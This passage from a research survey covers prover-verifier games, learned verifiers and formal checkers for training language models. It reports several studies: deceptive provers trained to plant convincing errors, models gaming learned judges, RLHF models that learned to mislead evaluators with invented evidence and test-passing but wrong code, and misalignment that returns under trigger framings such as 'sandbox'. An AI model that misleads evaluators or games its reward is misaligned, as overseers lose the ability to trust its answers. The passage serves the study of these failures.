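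They then added audits to check whether accepted answers were correct, and used the results to steer training away from accepted errors. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. The prompts all offered the same trick, so catching it in some answers probably helped discourage it in the others. A deceptive prover with many different tricks might require more audits, and even a quarter of the accepted answers would be a lot for people to check in a large training run.

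### Where exact checkers take over

Formal proof checkers can now verify many mathematical results without a learned verifier. Once someone has stated a theorem in the language of a checker such as Lean, the checker can verify every step of a proof exactly. Similar tools can check whether code meets a formal specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) used such tools to supply a model's training reward. The model's success rate rose from 17.2% to 36.6% on a code-writing benchmark whose programming language and checker were both absent from training.

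These tools can't check whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original question, so a learned verifier may still have to. But they can supply labels for training learned verifiers. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean to label every step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language. With the same training budget, verifiers trained on these labels beat those trained on an established set of human labels on four of five benchmarks. The two sets contained different kinds of solutions, so the advantage may come partly from training on proofs.

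Learned verifiers are therefore most useful for tasks with no exact check, such as open-ended research or requests that involve trade-offs. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that models improved most on open-ended requests when a learned reward model scored their responses. When an answer checker supplied the reward, their progress levelled off, whatever prompts they trained on.

But learned judges are easy to exploit in these areas. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), when models were trained with ordinary language-model judges, their scores from those judges rose while their scores from a stronger judge fell. Training against deceptive arguments could help, but trusted labels are hardest to get for these tasks.

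### Lost accuracy

Even with a label for every problem, the helpful prover in the arithmetic experiment ended up less accurate than a prover trained only to get right answers. Their accuracies were about 60% and 80%, according to Kim and Lee. This loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax.

Kirchner and colleagues think this comparison may be too pessimistic, because the helpful prover had to work out the answer and convince the verifier in the same text. They suggest letting one model solve the problem and another write the explanation. They also warn that rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks may teach it to hide its intentions, and that separating the explanation from the reasoning would avoid this.

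Kim and Lee built such a system, which they call a decoupled prover-verifier game:

1. They train a solver only to get right answers, then have it write 16 drafts for each problem.
2. A helpful "translator" rewrites a draft so that it is easier to check, and must keep the draft's answer.
3. A deceptive translator sees the draft and the correct answer, and writes a convincing solution with a wrong answer.
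4. The verifier learns from both translators' solutions, and the translators then train against the new verifier.

For each draft and role, the translator writes four versions, and the training program rescales their scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. These invented scores show the reward:

| Translation | Deceptive role | Helpful role, draft right | Helpful role, draft wrong |
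|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the role, rescaled score +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| Fits the role, rescaled score −0.5 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Doesn't fit the role | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The last column differs from the game in Kim and Lee's theorem, where the helpful translator always gains by being more convincing, even if the draft is wrong. In practice, they penalise it for defending a wrong answer too well. But the penalty is fairly weak. With four versions, the highest possible rescaled score is about 1.73, so an above-average defence of a wrong answer still earns more than a below-average one.

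They measured accuracy on 1,024 test problems:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver's answers after helpful translation | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original method | 22.3% |

The translator preserved the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation reduced accuracy very little. This was easy to achieve, because the prompt gave the translator the solver's answer and told it to end with that answer. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check. Their evidence for this is a set of sample solutions, including the one about library books that leaves out the final addition.

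The figure of 22.3% is also a poor estimate of how much the original method lowers accuracy. The solver could work through a problem before the translator wrote its explanation, but the prover in the comparison had to write its final solution straight away. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have been a main cause of its low accuracy. A fairer comparison would give that prover a private scratchpad and show the verifier only the finished solution.

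The models were also small and already old. Kim and Lee published training curves for only the first two of their eight rounds, so it's hard to tell whether the verifier kept improving. Translation may also fail on harder problems, where even a strong model can't always find the flaw in a long argument, as the obfuscated arguments problem shows.

### Training a skilled deceiver

A two-prover game trains a deceiver on purpose, but ordinary training might produce one by accident. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve of. They trained one model to answer questions about stories and another to write programs, without instructing either to deceive. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and ten minutes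 to judge each program.

Training made people more likely to approve of the answers but barely made the answers more accurate. With one reward model, the share of wrong answers people accepted on questions about stories rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With another, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The share of incorrect programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The story model learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and the programming model learned to write code that passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed on other inputs.

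Later work casts doubt on the size of this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models never saw the stories. The model answering the questions saw only a short opening section, which was not enough to determine the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases, so it had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

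Chandna and colleagues reran one of the story experiments with a newer model, and gave both it and the reward model the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, with no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. When they again withheld part of the text, accuracy hardly improved, but the newer model still didn't exploit the reward. They did not rerun the human tests or the programming experiment. They accept that training on human approval can reward deception, but question how strongly it does so in a realistic setup.

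Wen and colleagues also tested a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had an AUC of 0.993 on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs, but did no better than chance on the models that had become misleading by accident. A safeguard that catches a model trained to deceive may therefore miss other kinds of deception. The flaws in the training setup weaken this result too, since a model without the relevant text may have been guessing rather than knowingly misleading anyone.

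### Shared or separate weights

When both roles share one set of weights, as in the arithmetic experiment, a developer who deploys the helpful prover also deploys the deceptive one.

Prompts can limit how far bad behaviour spreads. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that this happened much less when the training prompt described the model as malicious and evil, and the model was then tested without that description.

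However, the behaviour can return when a later prompt resembles the ones used in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 models trained on requests for insecure code for educational purposes. They behaved well on ordinary tests but badly when the prompt had a similar educational framing. GPT-4o models trained on the same data showed almost no such effect. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trained a model with prompts that contained an invented word for quarantine. After training, mentioning "quarantine", "sandbox" or "simulation" in a prompt increased the model's bad behaviour, even though no test prompt contained the invented word.

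These experiments didn't involve provers, but the deceptive prompt in the arithmetic experiment also presented its errors as a study aid. Before deploying a helpful prover from such a game, a developer should test whether requests for practice problems or teaching material bring back the deceptive role.

A prover's behaviour depends on its reward as well as its prompt. Kenton and colleagues told their solver, Alice, to give wrong answers but rewarded it for convincing the judge, and it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. In a two-prover game, the deceptive prover's reward favours convincing wrong answers, so training does not push it towards correct ones in the same way.

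Giving the two provers separate weights would let a developer restrict or delete the deceptive one. It would also keep training for deception from interfering with training for helpfulness. But the developer would have to train and store a second large model. Kenton and colleagues estimate that separate weights would double the memory their debate training needs.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the deceptive prover could also be used outside the game, to supply flawed solutions for training critics. They didn't try this, but SPC's critic became more accurate overall after training on planted errors. For this purpose, a developer could save the deceptive solutions with their labels and delete the model that wrote them. To test a new verifier, the developer would have to keep the deceptive prover or train another, because the attacker has to adapt to the verifier.
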